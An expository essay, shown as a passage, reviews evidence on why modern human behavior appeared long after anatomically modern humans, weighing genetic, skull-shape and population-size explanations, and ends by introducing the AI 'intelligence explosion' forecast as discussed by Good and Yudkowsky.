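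Zollikofer's team digitally restored the skulls of an adult and a child of six or seven from Herto, and compared them with children and adults from Qafzeh and Skhul and with 125 recent skulls. The endocasts of the three fossil children did not differ significantly from those of living children (P = 0.36), but those of the fossil adults differed from those of living adults (P = 0.002). The early people had much larger faces relative to their brains than living people do. The researchers infer that brains were already much like ours by 160 ka, and that faces later shrank, perhaps because people ate softer food. When people took up farming and ate still softer food, skulls changed again in the same direction, though by less.

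Neubauer had rejected the face as the cause before that study, in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, because modern faces evolved long before the rounding began. Zollikofer's measurements weaken this argument by showing that since 160 ka the face has changed only moderately in shape but has shrunk a great deal. An early face could therefore look modern and still be large enough to affect the braincase. Neubauer's other point is harder to answer. In living people, the round shape develops within a few months around birth, while the brain is forming many of its connections and long before most of the face's growth.

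Three children are also too few for a test to detect anything but a large difference, and the fossil children lie at the edge of the modern range. When the researchers adjusted for the relative size of the face, the adults from Herto and Qafzeh still fell outside the modern range (P = 0.01). So the study gives good reason not to treat a round skull as a sign of a better brain, but it does not establish that the brains were the same. Neubauer himself accepts that mental functions need not have changed with the shape.

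The most useful fossil would be the skull of a one-year-old from before 100 ka. Its endocast should be more elongated than that of a one-year-old today if changes in the brain caused the rounding, but similar if changes in the face did. Researchers already have the skull of a newborn Neanderthal, so such a find is possible.

### Dating by population splits

Renfrew argued that the capacity for modern behavior must be older than the dispersal from Africa, because all the descendants of those who left share it. The same argument also applies to much earlier separations between populations within Africa. The oldest known separation is between the ancestors of the Khoe-San (the San hunter-gatherers and Khoekhoe herders of southern Africa) and those of everyone else.

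People on both sides of the division have the same mental abilities. The simplest explanations are that their common ancestors had these abilities too, or that the abilities arose later on one side and reached the other through gene flow, the movement of genes between populations when their members have children together. The abilities could also have evolved separately on each side. If the division dates to 300–200 ka and no important genes crossed it afterward, the abilities were present near the start of the first delay.

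Geneticists estimate the date from the mutations that differ between two people's DNA. But people within the ancestral population already differed genetically, and their descendants may have interbred after separating. Every date therefore depends on a model of how the populations separated and mixed.

Hollfelder, Breton and colleagues (2021), in *The deep population history in Africa*, found that the estimated date of a population split depends heavily on the method used. One common method, MSMC, estimates how the shared ancestors of two populations are spread over time and takes the midpoint as the date of the split. If the populations separated gradually, the midpoint falls well after the separation began. MSMC dates the Khoe-San division to 160–90 ka, while other methods date it to 340–200 ka.

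Recent mixing also makes the split look too young. All living Khoe-San groups have some ancestors who came from eastern Africa or Eurasia within the last 2,000 years. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* describes how researchers avoided this problem by using the genome of a boy who lived in southern Africa about 2,000 years ago, before the newcomers arrived. His DNA gives an earlier date for the split than the DNA of living people does.

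Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, reached the opposite conclusion from 290 genomes, including 44 newly sequenced ones from the Nama, a Khoe-San people. In their best models, at least two slightly different populations lived in Africa and exchanged members for hundreds of thousands of years. The ancestors of the Nama last belonged to the same population as those of other Africans at 135 to 120 ka, and this date was no earlier than about 140 ka in any model that fitted well. The researchers think earlier estimates vary so much because they were based on the assumption that populations branch like a tree.

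| Estimate | Date of the Khoe-San division |
|---|---|
| Methods other than MSMC, in Hollfelder and colleagues' review | 340–200 ka |
| MSMC, in the same review | 160–90 ka |
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 135–120 ka |

Older dates for the division make a stronger case for an early capacity for modern behavior, but only if little gene flow followed. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* dates the division to 300–200 ka, but also reports that studies consistently find occasional gene flow between all the African hunter-gatherer lineages.

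Even a little interbreeding between populations would help a useful gene variant spread. In one of Ragsdale's models, about four in every 100,000 gene copies crossed between the ancestors of the Nama and those of eastern Africans in each generation. Suppose a new variant is already common on one side, and the other side has 10,000 people, each with two copies of every gene. Then 0.8 copies of the variant arrive per generation. If the variant has a 1 percent advantage, each arriving copy has roughly a 2 percent chance of escaping early loss by bad luck, so one would take hold about every 60 generations, or 1,700 years.

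A mutation would take longer to spread through the new population. With a 1 percent advantage, it takes about 920 generations, or 26,000 years, to go from 1 percent of gene copies to 99 percent. With a 5 percent advantage, it takes about 5,000 years. A late mutation could therefore have reached everyone's ancestors, but one that arose at 50 ka would have needed a large advantage to do so before people had scattered from southern Africa to Australia.

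### Ancient genomes from southern Africa

The largest study of ancient African DNA so far makes later gene flow into southern Africa look less likely. Mattias Jakobsson and his team analyzed the genomes of 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. In Uppsala University's *Ten-thousand-year-old genomes from southern Africa change picture of human evolution*, Jakobsson says this population seems to have been genetically separate for at least 200,000 years, with no clear sign of newcomers until about 1,400 years ago.

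If that is right, a mutation that arose elsewhere in Africa at 50 ka could hardly have reached these people, though one that arose among them could have spread north. People in Malawi had some southern ancestry about 8,000 years ago, and earlier movements north are possible. Marlize Lombard, an archaeologist on the team, suggests that complex behavior developed in southern Africa from about 100 ka and then spread north with people's genes and technologies. The question remains open, because *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson Lab, Nature, 2025) calls the isolation "partial", and Ragsdale's models include some movement in both directions.

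Many of the remains came from one rock shelter, Matjes River, whose layers date from about 10,000 to 1,500 years ago. Toolmaking differed from period to period, but the people remained almost identical genetically. Tools can evidently change several times without any change in the population, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a new kind of mind from new tools alone.

The team also looked for genetic changes that might have made *Homo sapiens* distinctive. They found 79 variants that alter how genes work and are present in every person they analyzed but missing in Neanderthals, Denisovans (another extinct human group), chimpanzees and gorillas. Early southern Africans were especially useful because they had many variants that other populations have lost, which helped the team rule out changes that only seemed universal.

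More than 40 percent of the variants are associated with neurons and brain growth, and several of the genes have links to attention. But a great many human genes are active in the brain, so these associations alone are not strong evidence of a genetic basis for the modern mind. Only the group affecting the kidneys was clearly overrepresented, possibly because people who cool themselves by sweating need good control of their body fluids.

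If southern Africans were separate for 200,000 years and received almost no genes from outside, most of the genetic variants they share with everyone else are at least that old, apart from any that spread from the south. Such variants might explain how *Homo sapiens* came to differ from Neanderthals, but they arose too early to explain why the first delay ended.

### Language by 135 ka

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years*, apply the argument from population splits to language. Every living population has language, and the world's roughly 7,000 languages are built in strikingly similar ways. If the capacity for language had evolved after the first division, they argue, some populations would lack language or communicate in a fundamentally different way. No such population is known, so the capacity must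 be at least as old as the division.

To date the division, they collected 15 genetic studies from 2007 to 2023. The upper estimates ranged from 210 to 110 ka and the lower ones from 178 to 53 ka. For the nine whole-genome studies, the median upper estimate was 162 ka and the median lower estimate was 108 ka, which gives a midpoint of 135 ka.

That figure depends on which studies they included. None of the 15 has an upper estimate above 210 ka, although Hollfelder's team reports that several methods give 340–200 ka. At least five of the nine whole-genome estimates come from MSMC or a closely related method, which tends to give younger dates, so some of the agreement among them reflects a shared method. An older division would not weaken the argument, because it would only move the latest possible date for the capacity to before 135 ka.

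Gene flow is the more serious difficulty. A useful capacity for language could have evolved after the populations divided and then spread between them, so that everyone has it today. Skull shape shows why we can't reliably date a trait from the fact that everyone shares it. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* reports that living populations largely share a rounded braincase. By Miyagawa's reasoning, it should have existed before 135 ka, but Neubauer's fossils suggest that it became fully modern only after 100 ka. Either genes for it spread later, or several populations developed it separately, perhaps because their diets changed in similar ways. In either case, the fact that everyone has a trait would not show that their common ancestors had it.

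The universality of language still counts against a genetic origin for it at about 40 ka. *What is human language, when did it evolve* questions that date because people had already left Africa by then. At the other extreme, Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make language about half a million years old. Universality is compatible with that date too, since it sets only a latest date for the origin of language.

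Miyagawa and colleagues, including Ian Tattersall, think, as Tattersall did earlier, that language triggered the modern behavior that became common after about 100 ka. They see the 35,000 years between 135 ka and 100 ka as the time language took to organize that behavior. But 135 ka is the latest date for the capacity for language and doesn't tell us when people started talking. The real interval could have been several times as long, or people could have had the capacity long before they invented a language. The length of the gap is therefore no evidence that language was the trigger.

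### FOXP2, TKTL1 and NOVA1

Other researchers have looked for individual genes that might have changed the human mind. FOXP2 became the most famous because a damaged copy causes severe speech and language problems in a British family known as KE. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids, the units that make up proteins. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported signs that natural selection had spread the human version within the last 200,000 years, which seemed to link a gene involved in speech to the rise of modern humans.

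Later findings undermined the link. Neanderthals had the same two changes, so the changes are probably older than the split between the two species. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues repeated the search for selection with many more people from more varied populations. They found no sign that the gene had spread recently, and traced the earlier result to its small and unrepresentative sample. The review *FOXP2* accepts the earlier claim of selection, but notes that one of the two changes evolved separately in some carnivores and bats, so that change alone cannot explain anything uniquely human.

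*The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports that mice with the human version of FOXP2 learn differently and have altered nerve cells in circuits connecting the cortex with deeper parts of the brain. It also mentions a change in how the gene is regulated that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. But ordinary variation in the gene seems to matter little. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no connection between language ability and 13 common variants tested in 812 people. The KE family shows that people need a working FOXP2 gene to speak normally, but it doesn't show that speech began when the gene changed.

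In a 2022 study, Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues examined a single amino acid in the protein made by the gene TKTL1, which differs between nearly all living people and Neanderthals. They put each version of the gene into the developing brains of mice, and only the modern version increased the number of a type of cell that produces neurons. Ferrets given the modern version also made more neurons. Human brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells) produced fewer neurons when given the archaic version. The researchers inferred that modern humans made more neurons than Neanderthals in the frontal part of the brain.

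Roberto Herai, Alysson Muotri and colleagues objected that some living people carry the archaic version. Pinson's team replied that they knew this, that the carriers have no obvious problems, and that the effect on adult brains is a separate question. The reply is fair, but it leaves little reason to think modern thought depended on this change.

Muotri's group had done similar work on NOVA1, a gene that helps control how cells edit the genetic messages they use to make proteins. In 2021 Cleber Trujillo, Muotri and colleagues used gene editing to give human organoids the archaic version, which also differs from the modern one by one amino acid. The organoids were smaller, with rougher surfaces, and their neurons connected differently. Tomislav Maricic and colleagues then argued that the gene editing might have removed one copy of the gene from the cells, and that this damage could have caused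 the differences.

In the 2025 experiment, Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues used mice instead of organoids, giving them the modern human version of NOVA1. This changed the patterns of high-pitched calls made by pups separated from their mothers and by adult males courting females. The study is good evidence that the change in the gene can affect vocal behavior, but altered mouse calls are very different from human grammar. In a database of about 650,000 people, only six had the archaic version of NOVA1.

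None of this work shows when a behavior began. A variant that all or nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked could have arisen at 500 ka, 300 ka or 150 ka, and could then have taken tens of thousands of years to spread. Its present effect may also depend on other genes that changed before or after it. Even if a variant made speech clearer as soon as it appeared, that might not have led people to make anything archaeologists could find.

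### Many genes at once

Perhaps many genes made the difference, rather than one. In *Evolution of genetic networks for human creativity*, Zwir, Del-Val and colleagues (2021) began with 972 genes that they had linked to personality in 2,149 Finns, using a 240-item questionnaire. They sorted the genes into overlapping networks for emotional reactivity, self-control and self-awareness, and treated the self-awareness network as the basis of creativity. Then they checked which genes also appeared in the genomes of Neanderthals and chimpanzees.

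"Evolution of genetic networks for human creativity" compared personality-related genes in modern humans, Neanderthals and chimpanzees. It found 267 of these genes only in modern humans, and the species differed most in the self-awareness network. It concluded that these 267 genes helped make modern people creative, sociable and long-lived.

There are strong reasons to doubt this. About 95 percent of the 267 genes do not code for proteins, and many produce RNA whose function is hard to establish. Such genes are easy to miss in the databases for other species, so a species may have a gene that its database lacks. The same problem may have affected another 48 genes, which appeared in chimpanzees and modern humans but not in Neanderthals. The common ancestor of all three probably had these genes, so Neanderthals would have had to lose every one. They may have lost some, but incomplete data is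 a simpler explanation for most of them.

Another problem is that the researchers chose genes because they help explain why living people differ in personality, but all living people share behavioral modernity. The study also does not date the changes. The researchers link them to creativity after 100 ka because the archaeological record suggests that creativity increased then.

The general idea that many genes contributed is much more plausible than this particular list, but it is hard to test. Suppose 1,000 places in the genome each have a small and equal effect on some ability, and at each place half the gene copies are the helpful version. If selection raised that share from 50 to 52 percent everywhere, the average person would have 40 more helpful copies. The standard deviation between people would be about 22 copies, so the average would rise by 1.8 standard deviations. Ability would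 change a lot without any new gene appearing or any one gene changing enough to stand out.

Such a change could have happened during the first delay, although nothing yet shows that it did. If it came after the populations had split, selection would have had to produce much the same result in each of them, or gene flow would have had to spread it.

### What a late mutation would have left behind

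A single mutation that spread to everyone at about 50 ka should be easier to find, because everyone's copy of that stretch of DNA would descend from one person who lived not long before. In *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018), the geneticist David Reich reports that his group searched for such stretches. Apart from the DNA that people inherit only from their mothers or only from their fathers, they found none where all living people share an ancestor more recent than about 320,000 years ago.

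This is the best genetic evidence against Klein's version of a late change in the brain, and it does not depend on the disputed date of the Khoe-San division. It still allows for many small changes, because variants that were already common when selection began to favor them do not trace back to one recent person. Changes before or soon after the first *Homo sapiens* also remain possible, including whatever gave our ancestors language.

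DNA from Africans who lived between 300 and 100 ka would narrow this down considerably. If it lacked variants that are now universal, we would know that those variants spread during the delay. If it already had them, a genetic explanation would have to rely on subtler changes. But DNA survives badly in hot climates. When Hollfelder's team wrote in 2021, the oldest African genomes were only 15,000 years old, from people who lived after the first delay had ended.

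## Whether population size explains cultural complexity

The population explanation is easier to test than the idea of a late change in the brain. Recent societies differ widely in size, researchers can form larger and smaller groups in a laboratory, and climate records and DNA give rough estimates of how many people once lived in a region. If the population explanation is right, larger or better-connected populations should have more complex culture in all these cases.

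Researchers disagree sharply about whether population size explains cultural complexity. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the models by Henrich and by Powell's team rest on unsupported assumptions and do not fit the data. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the critics had misread the models and left out much of the evidence.

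### The toolkits of recent societies

Most studies of recent societies measure complexity with a method developed by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt. He counted the kinds of tools people used to get food and the distinct parts in each. A plain digging stick has one part, while a harpoon with a shaft, head, line and float has at least four.

In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd used this method to compare the tools that ten island societies in Oceania used to get food from the sea. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds, and Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, the sort of diminishing return that Henrich's equation predicts. The relationship was loose, however. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, while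 Tikopia, with 1,500, had 22.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard is one of the main critics of the population view, so a wish to support it is unlikely to explain this result.

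In 2005 Collard and two colleagues compared 20 forager groups and found that toolkits varied with the risk of running out of food, not with population size. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have good reason to make specialized tools that seldom fail, and such tools usually have more parts. A simple spear may be enough when other food is nearby.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for cultural complexity. Two studies, one of Oceania and one of farmers and herders, supported population size as an explanation, and the other six did not. Four of those six linked complexity only to environmental risk, and one linked it to both risk and how often people moved. The last favored a change in ecological and demographic conditions over population size.

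The evidence is less one-sided than a count of six to two suggests. Henrich and colleagues point out that several of the negative studies use the same or very similar data, and that one contains no empirical test. But neither of the two positive studies allowed for specialization. In a large society, some people can spend most of their time building canoes or working metal, and they may make more complex things because they get more practice. This would link population size to complex tools even if the number of people a learner could copy made no difference.

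Henrich and colleagues also object that the forager studies count only the members of each group and not the neighbors they learn from. For example, one of the negative studies found no link between population size and the variety of stone points in prehistoric Texas, but people there had acquired the bow and arrow through contact with other regions. On an island, the number of inhabitants is a better guide to how many people share information.

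This could explain why population size matters in Oceania and not among mainland foragers. It does not explain why population size also matters among Collard's farmers and herders, who lived on several continents and could have had neighbors to learn from. The forager studies also did not measure contact, so nobody knows whether accounting for it would change their results. For now, we can infer little about a forager group's tools from the number of people in it. This is a problem for any account of the first delay that relies on head counts alone, because everyone was a forager then.

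### Tasmania

Henrich built his model for the Tasmanian case. That case depends on an argument by the archaeologist Rhys Jones that Tasmanian technology declined from the time the sea isolated the island, between 12 and 10 ka, until Europeans arrived.

According to Vaesen and colleagues, archaeologists know of only one kind of artifact that the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point, which they gave up around 4 ka. To make one, a person simply broke a long bone and rubbed the end against a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters, shell necklaces and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. In Henrich's model, a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, which is the opposite of what happened. The timing also fits the model poorly, because the Tasmanians kept making bone points for at least 6,000 years, or more than 200 generations,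 after the sea had isolated them.

Henrich and colleagues left the details of the Tasmanian case for a separate paper, but they say that researchers should consider the whole set of techniques the bone tools belonged to. If people used the points to sew fitted clothing, for instance, the points might have disappeared because people had lost the much harder craft of making the clothes. Henrich (2006) had already said that "skill" included knowledge. This argument could rescue the model, but it requires evidence that Tasmanians once had such a craft and lost it through poor learning.

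*The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a further reply to Henrich, argues that models linking cultural complexity to population size contradict data from other hunter-gatherers. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the objection is that some small populations maintain highly complex technologies. These cases count against the model only if the populations were also isolated. Tasmania was a good test because it was isolated, but the one known cultural loss there fits the model's prediction poorly.

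### Groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many people each learner can copy. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, which brought a larger reward but was easier to get wrong. They then made their own over several rounds and could choose which group members to copy.

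Small groups were much more likely to lose the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Larger groups more often kept both tools and improved them. Group size made a difference even though players did not always copy the most successful person. Larger groups also did better in other experiments, with tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles.

In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found in two experiments that people made no better paper planes when they had more people to learn from. Henrich and colleagues reply that the task was probably too easy to show an effect. This is reasonable, because their theory predicts that even a small group can maintain an easy skill.

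The second experiment, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), compared populations of different sizes over several experimental generations and measured how far the planes flew. The smallest populations improved the most. An easy task might explain why large populations had no advantage, but not why small ones did better. Perhaps people who saw many designs combined features that did not work together, or had too little time to study the best one.

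Derex and Boyd showed in 2016 that the pattern of contact matters as well as the number of people. They compared groups of the same size in a computer game that rewarded combining different lines of invention. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, and in others only some members were in contact at a time. The fully connected groups soon settled on the same solutions, while the partly connected groups kept more variety and produced complex solutions that no fully connected group found. Migliano and Vinicius's account of forager networks would predict this result.

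These experiments are the best evidence that group size can affect culture, because the researchers set the size themselves. But they compare groups of 2 and 16 rather than populations of 500 and 5,000, and players learn for minutes or hours rather than throughout childhood.

The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied learning in a setting closer to ordinary life, measuring how well women in Tonga learned an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their results followed the lopsided curve in Henrich's model, and Bell's figures suggested that the technique could easily decline if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost it once, after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from an old piece in a museum.

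### Whom people copy

Much of the dispute about the models concerns Henrich's assumption that every learner copies the best adult. Simulations by Krist Vaesen show that the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy whatever is most common or if children learn only from a parent. If people copy at random, the link appears only at certain population sizes. Several studies of small societies report that people learn mostly from their parents, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the models do not describe how people in the past learned.

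The reply is that people usually learn from their parents first and from others later. Aka foragers in Central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from the parent of the same sex, but in the same study, boys and young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. People may also forget how much they learned from others. Robert Aunger compared adults' food taboos in the Congo Basin with those of their parents and found that people had changed their taboos after about age 20, under the influence of friends and acquaintances outside the family.

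This evidence is convincing, but it only slightly weakens the case for Henrich's threshold, which does not depend on how often people copy experts, as long as some do. If only one learner in ten copies the best adult and the rest copy their parents, skill changes at a tenth of the speed. The evidence leaves open how fast culture would have grown once a population had passed the threshold.

Vaesen and colleagues also ask why a loss of skill should make people give up a tool. Suppose a village catches 100 fish a day with nets, then loses some of its best net makers and catches only 90. The villagers might practice more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch because they have fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues reply that people who forget how to make bowstrings end up with no bow, rather than a slightly worse one, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too.

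The better example depends on the tool. A shell bead seems more like the net, because a badly pierced bead can still hang on a string. Poor copying might therefore explain why people gave up a complicated weapon, but it should have made their beads worse before the beads disappeared. If the last beads in a region are as good as the first, people probably stopped making them for another reason.

The models' results also depend on how complexity is defined. Henrich treats a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead uses Herbert Simon's definition, which is based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Under that definition, population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues reply that it still mattered in this model when people copied the best performer, and that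 the effect vanished mainly where copying errors were so large that learners got almost random results. Both sides' models show an effect of population size under some conditions, but neither side has shown how often those conditions held in the Stone Age.

### Rock art and population density

The most careful statistical test on the deep past uses rock art. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* (Walker, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) models a new practice like an infectious disease. Communities that make rock art can pass the practice to others, but they can lose it, for example when the people who know how to make the art die.

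In their model, β is the rate at which the practice spreads, γ is the rate at which communities lose it, and ρ is population density. Walker's team assumes that contact between communities increases with the square root of density. When few communities make rock art, it therefore spreads at a rate of β√ρ and disappears at a rate of γ. It can last only if β√ρ is greater than γ, which gives a critical density, ρ*:

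ρ* = (γ/β)²

If communities lose the practice of making rock art twice as fast, they need four times the population density to keep it. Above the critical density ρ*, the share of communities that make rock art settles at 1 − √(ρ*/ρ), where ρ is the population density.

The researchers collected 133 dated rock art sites and used the 119 that were less than 46,300 years old and in the main latitudes for rock art. They divided the land into cells about 100 km wide and time into 25-year steps. Simulations of past climate and human expansion supplied a population density for each cell at each step. The researchers compared the densities where and when rock art first appeared with those in the 9.8 million combinations of cell and time step without a first appearance.

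| | Cells where rock art first appears | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 119 | about 9.8 million |
| Median density per 100 km² | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Share below the estimated critical density | 5% | more than 40% |

The estimated critical density was 12.3 people per 100 square kilometers, with a likely range of 7.4 to 16.6. Only six sites were below it, compared with about 50 expected if rock art were unrelated to density. A model with a critical density also fitted the data better than one in which rock art increased in proportion to the population. All 37 sites with exact, direct dates were above the critical density. With a second set of population estimates, the pattern was weaker but still clear, as 18 of 93 sites (19 percent) fell below the critical density, compared with 46 percent of other cells.

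The study tests a prediction that could have failed, but its population estimates depend mainly on how much plant growth the climate allowed, so it cannot easily separate the effect of more people from the effect of richer land. Where food was plentiful, people might have stayed longer near the same rock shelter and had more reason to decorate it. The sample is also uneven. Almost half the sites are in Australia, and researchers have reported little rock art in equatorial Africa, even though many people lived there in the simulations. Walker and colleagues therefore describe high population density as necessary but not sufficient for lasting rock art.

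The study provides less evidence about the first delay. Sixty percent of the sites are under 10,000 years old, and only about 4 percent are older than 40,000. Its critical density is also nearly 400 times the one Powell's team estimated from Europe at 45 ka. The two estimates come from different methods and concern different practices, so they need not agree. But the gap is so large that we can't use either to determine whether Africa at 150 ka had enough people for ornaments to become common.

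### A simulation of Africa since 200 ka

Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, cover much more of the first delay. They used 1,242 dated archaeological assemblages to work out which climates suited people, then simulated how populations across Africa grew, shrank and moved as the climate changed. They kept the 1,000 simulations that best matched the genetic differences among living and ancient African hunter-gatherers.

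They tested the result against skull shape, which they had not used to build the model. Across 45 skulls from 14 populations, the more genetically distant two populations were in the simulation, the more their skulls tended to differ in shape (correlation 0.46). This is good evidence that the simulation is at least partly right about which populations were separate and when.

The researchers also set changes in population and contact beside the dates of innovations.

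| Region | Change in the simulation | Finds from about that time | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Africa | more people and contact at about 185, 160 and 137 ka | Aterian tools at about 140 ka, shell beads from at least 142 ka | close to the last peak, but the beads may be older |
| Central Africa | growth at around 90 ka | bone points at Katanda, about 88 ka | close, if the date is right |
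| Southern Africa | growth from 95 ka, with a peak at about 80 ka | engraved ochre at Blombos, engraved eggshell at Diepkloof | close for the ochre, but the eggshell may be 20,000 years later |
| Most of Africa | wide contact at 70–65 ka | small tools at Panga ya Saidi, Still Bay and Howiesons Poort tools | close for Panga ya Saidi, but the Still Bay at Blombos began by 78 ka |

(The Aterian is a North African toolmaking tradition known for points with a stem that fits into a handle.)

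Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues noted these matches but did not test them statistically. They say that agreement between the dates does not show that population caused the innovations, and they list several exceptions. Some matches would be likely by chance alone. For example, a date chosen at random between 190 and 130 ka has an even chance of falling within 5,000 years of one of the three peaks in northwestern Africa. A proper test would require listing the innovations in advance, deciding how close a match must be, and counting how many would match if the dates were shuffled.

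The simulation also has southern Africa well connected for most of the past 200,000 years. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues see this as explaining why complex culture appeared there early and kept appearing. But people in the region stopped making engravings and several kinds of tool, and they left no known ornaments from the first half of the period. If they were well connected throughout, something else must explain both the late start of ornaments and the later losses.

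### Why DNA is a poor guide to contact

Genetic estimates of past population size can contradict each other. In the simulation, the population of southern Africa grows between 95 and 80 ka. Vaesen and colleagues cite a genetic study in which African populations shrink between 90 and 75 ka, when modern behavior was supposedly spreading there. The same study puts Europe's population at a low point when the Upper Paleolithic began. If that is right, most of the match Powell's team found between population and culture disappears.

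Henrich and colleagues answer that such estimates, which are based on genetic diversity, do not measure how many people were in contact. When a population splits into isolated groups, different genetic variants survive in different groups, so the population as a whole can stay diverse for longer. An estimate of its size that assumes a single well-mixed population will then be too high.

A formula that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright shows how large this effect can be. For a population that has long consisted of many equal groups, the effective size, Nₑ, is roughly:

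Nₑ = N × (1 + 1/(4M))

Here N is the total number of breeding adults, and M is the number of newcomers who join each group per generation. Suppose 10,000 adults live in 100 groups. If each group receives ten newcomers per generation, the effective size is 10,250. If each group receives only one newcomer every ten generations, the effective size is about 35,000. The genetic estimate more than triples, even though the number of people is the same and learners have far less contact with other groups.

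Isolation can therefore raise genetic estimates of a population's size while leaving people with fewer others to learn a craft from. A fall in effective size might even mean that groups had started to mix. This weakens Vaesen and colleagues' evidence against Powell's team, but also the original match, which relied on genetic estimates too. Powell's team tried to reduce the problem by trusting the estimates only for regions with evidence of mixing.

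Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the match. They say that culture should become more complex whenever a population grows, not just when it reaches a critical density, and that the dates for sub-Saharan Africa, much of Asia and Australia do not fit this pattern. But this test requires more detail than the archaeological record can provide. In Henrich's equation, growth from 2,000 to 2,400 learners raises the difficulty of the hardest skill they can keep by only about 2 percent, which is too small a change for archaeologists to detect.

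Stone and shells carried far from their source would be a better guide to contact between groups than genes, if archaeologists measured them the same way at many sites.

### Culture as a cause of population growth

Even a perfect correlation between population size and cultural complexity would not show which caused the other. Hawaii, for instance, may have had many people partly because of its fishing gear. The simulation of Africa shows more people and more contact after about 70 ka, partly because people had begun to live in more seasonal environments. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues suggest that new cultural practices may have helped them live there. If so, earlier innovations caused some of the population growth that seems to explain later ones.

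The rock art study mostly avoids this problem because its population estimates are based on climate rather than technology. The estimates therefore leave out any population growth that better technology produced. The laboratory experiments avoid the problem completely because the number of players in a group, such as four or 16, did not depend on how good their nets were.

### What it means to call population "the cause"

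In *Expanding the causal menu*, the philosophers Ronald Planer and Ross Pain argue that researchers often talk past each other because they mean different things by "cause". When someone lights a fire with a match, both the match and the oxygen in the air are causes, since there would have been no fire without either. Planer and Pain call the oxygen a "potential difference maker" because it was there all along, and the striking of the match an "actual difference maker" because it was what changed.

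They add that some causes only determine whether something happens, while others also control how much. Striking a match lights a gas burner, but turning the knob also raises or lowers the flame. They call a cause like the knob "specific" because small changes in it produce small changes in the result.

People make several claims about population's role in the first delay. The laboratory experiments support the weakest one, that group size can affect culture. To show that it did so in Africa, researchers need evidence that the number of people in contact changed at the right times. To show that the effect was graded, they need evidence that culture rose and fell with that number. Walker's model has both a threshold and a graded effect, because rock art cannot last below the critical density and becomes steadily more common above it.

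Planer and Pain leave open whether the mind changed during the first delay, but they reject such a change as the reason beads and engravings came and went, because an inherited ability would not appear and disappear like that. Population density could have risen and fallen, though there is little direct evidence that it did. According to a study they cite, human faces became less heavily built over the last 200,000 years, possibly because people became more tolerant as they lived closer together. If so, density rose fairly steadily, which might explain why culture eventually became richer but not why people lost some practices along the way.

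Changes in risk could also have made culture more or less complex, because the climate changed repeatedly and the danger of running out of food changed with it. To illustrate their terms, Planer and Pain imagine a history in which the mind stayed the same, population made some difference, and risk controlled how complex culture was at any given time. They do not claim that this happened.

Their distinction also means that the two sides of the dispute over foragers conflict less than they seem to. The studies that favor risk mostly compare groups in different places, while the population models mainly describe change over time. Risk could explain why people in the Arctic have more complex tools than people in the tropics, and a loss of contact could still explain why one African population gave up its beads. To show that it did, archaeologists would need to find, for example, that stone and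 shells from distant places became rare in southern Africa shortly before the beads and engravings disappeared. If they became rare only afterward, or not at all, loss of contact would be an unlikely cause.

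## What the delay implies for a new optimizer

An optimizer is any process that searches for better solutions, such as natural selection, human thought or an AI system. Natural selection produced humans, a new and much faster optimizer that changed the world very little for most of its existence. Several writers on AI use this history to forecast how soon a very capable AI system would have large effects. Some take it as evidence for a long wait, and others for a sudden jump.

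### What an intelligence explosion is

The disputed forecast is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems and the gains compound quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

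In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment. Suppose the first improvement makes a system better by one unit, and each improvement enables another k times as large. If k is 0.5, the improvements never add up to more than 2 units, and if k is 0.9, never more than 10. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth improvement is more than 100 times as large as the first, and the total has no limit.

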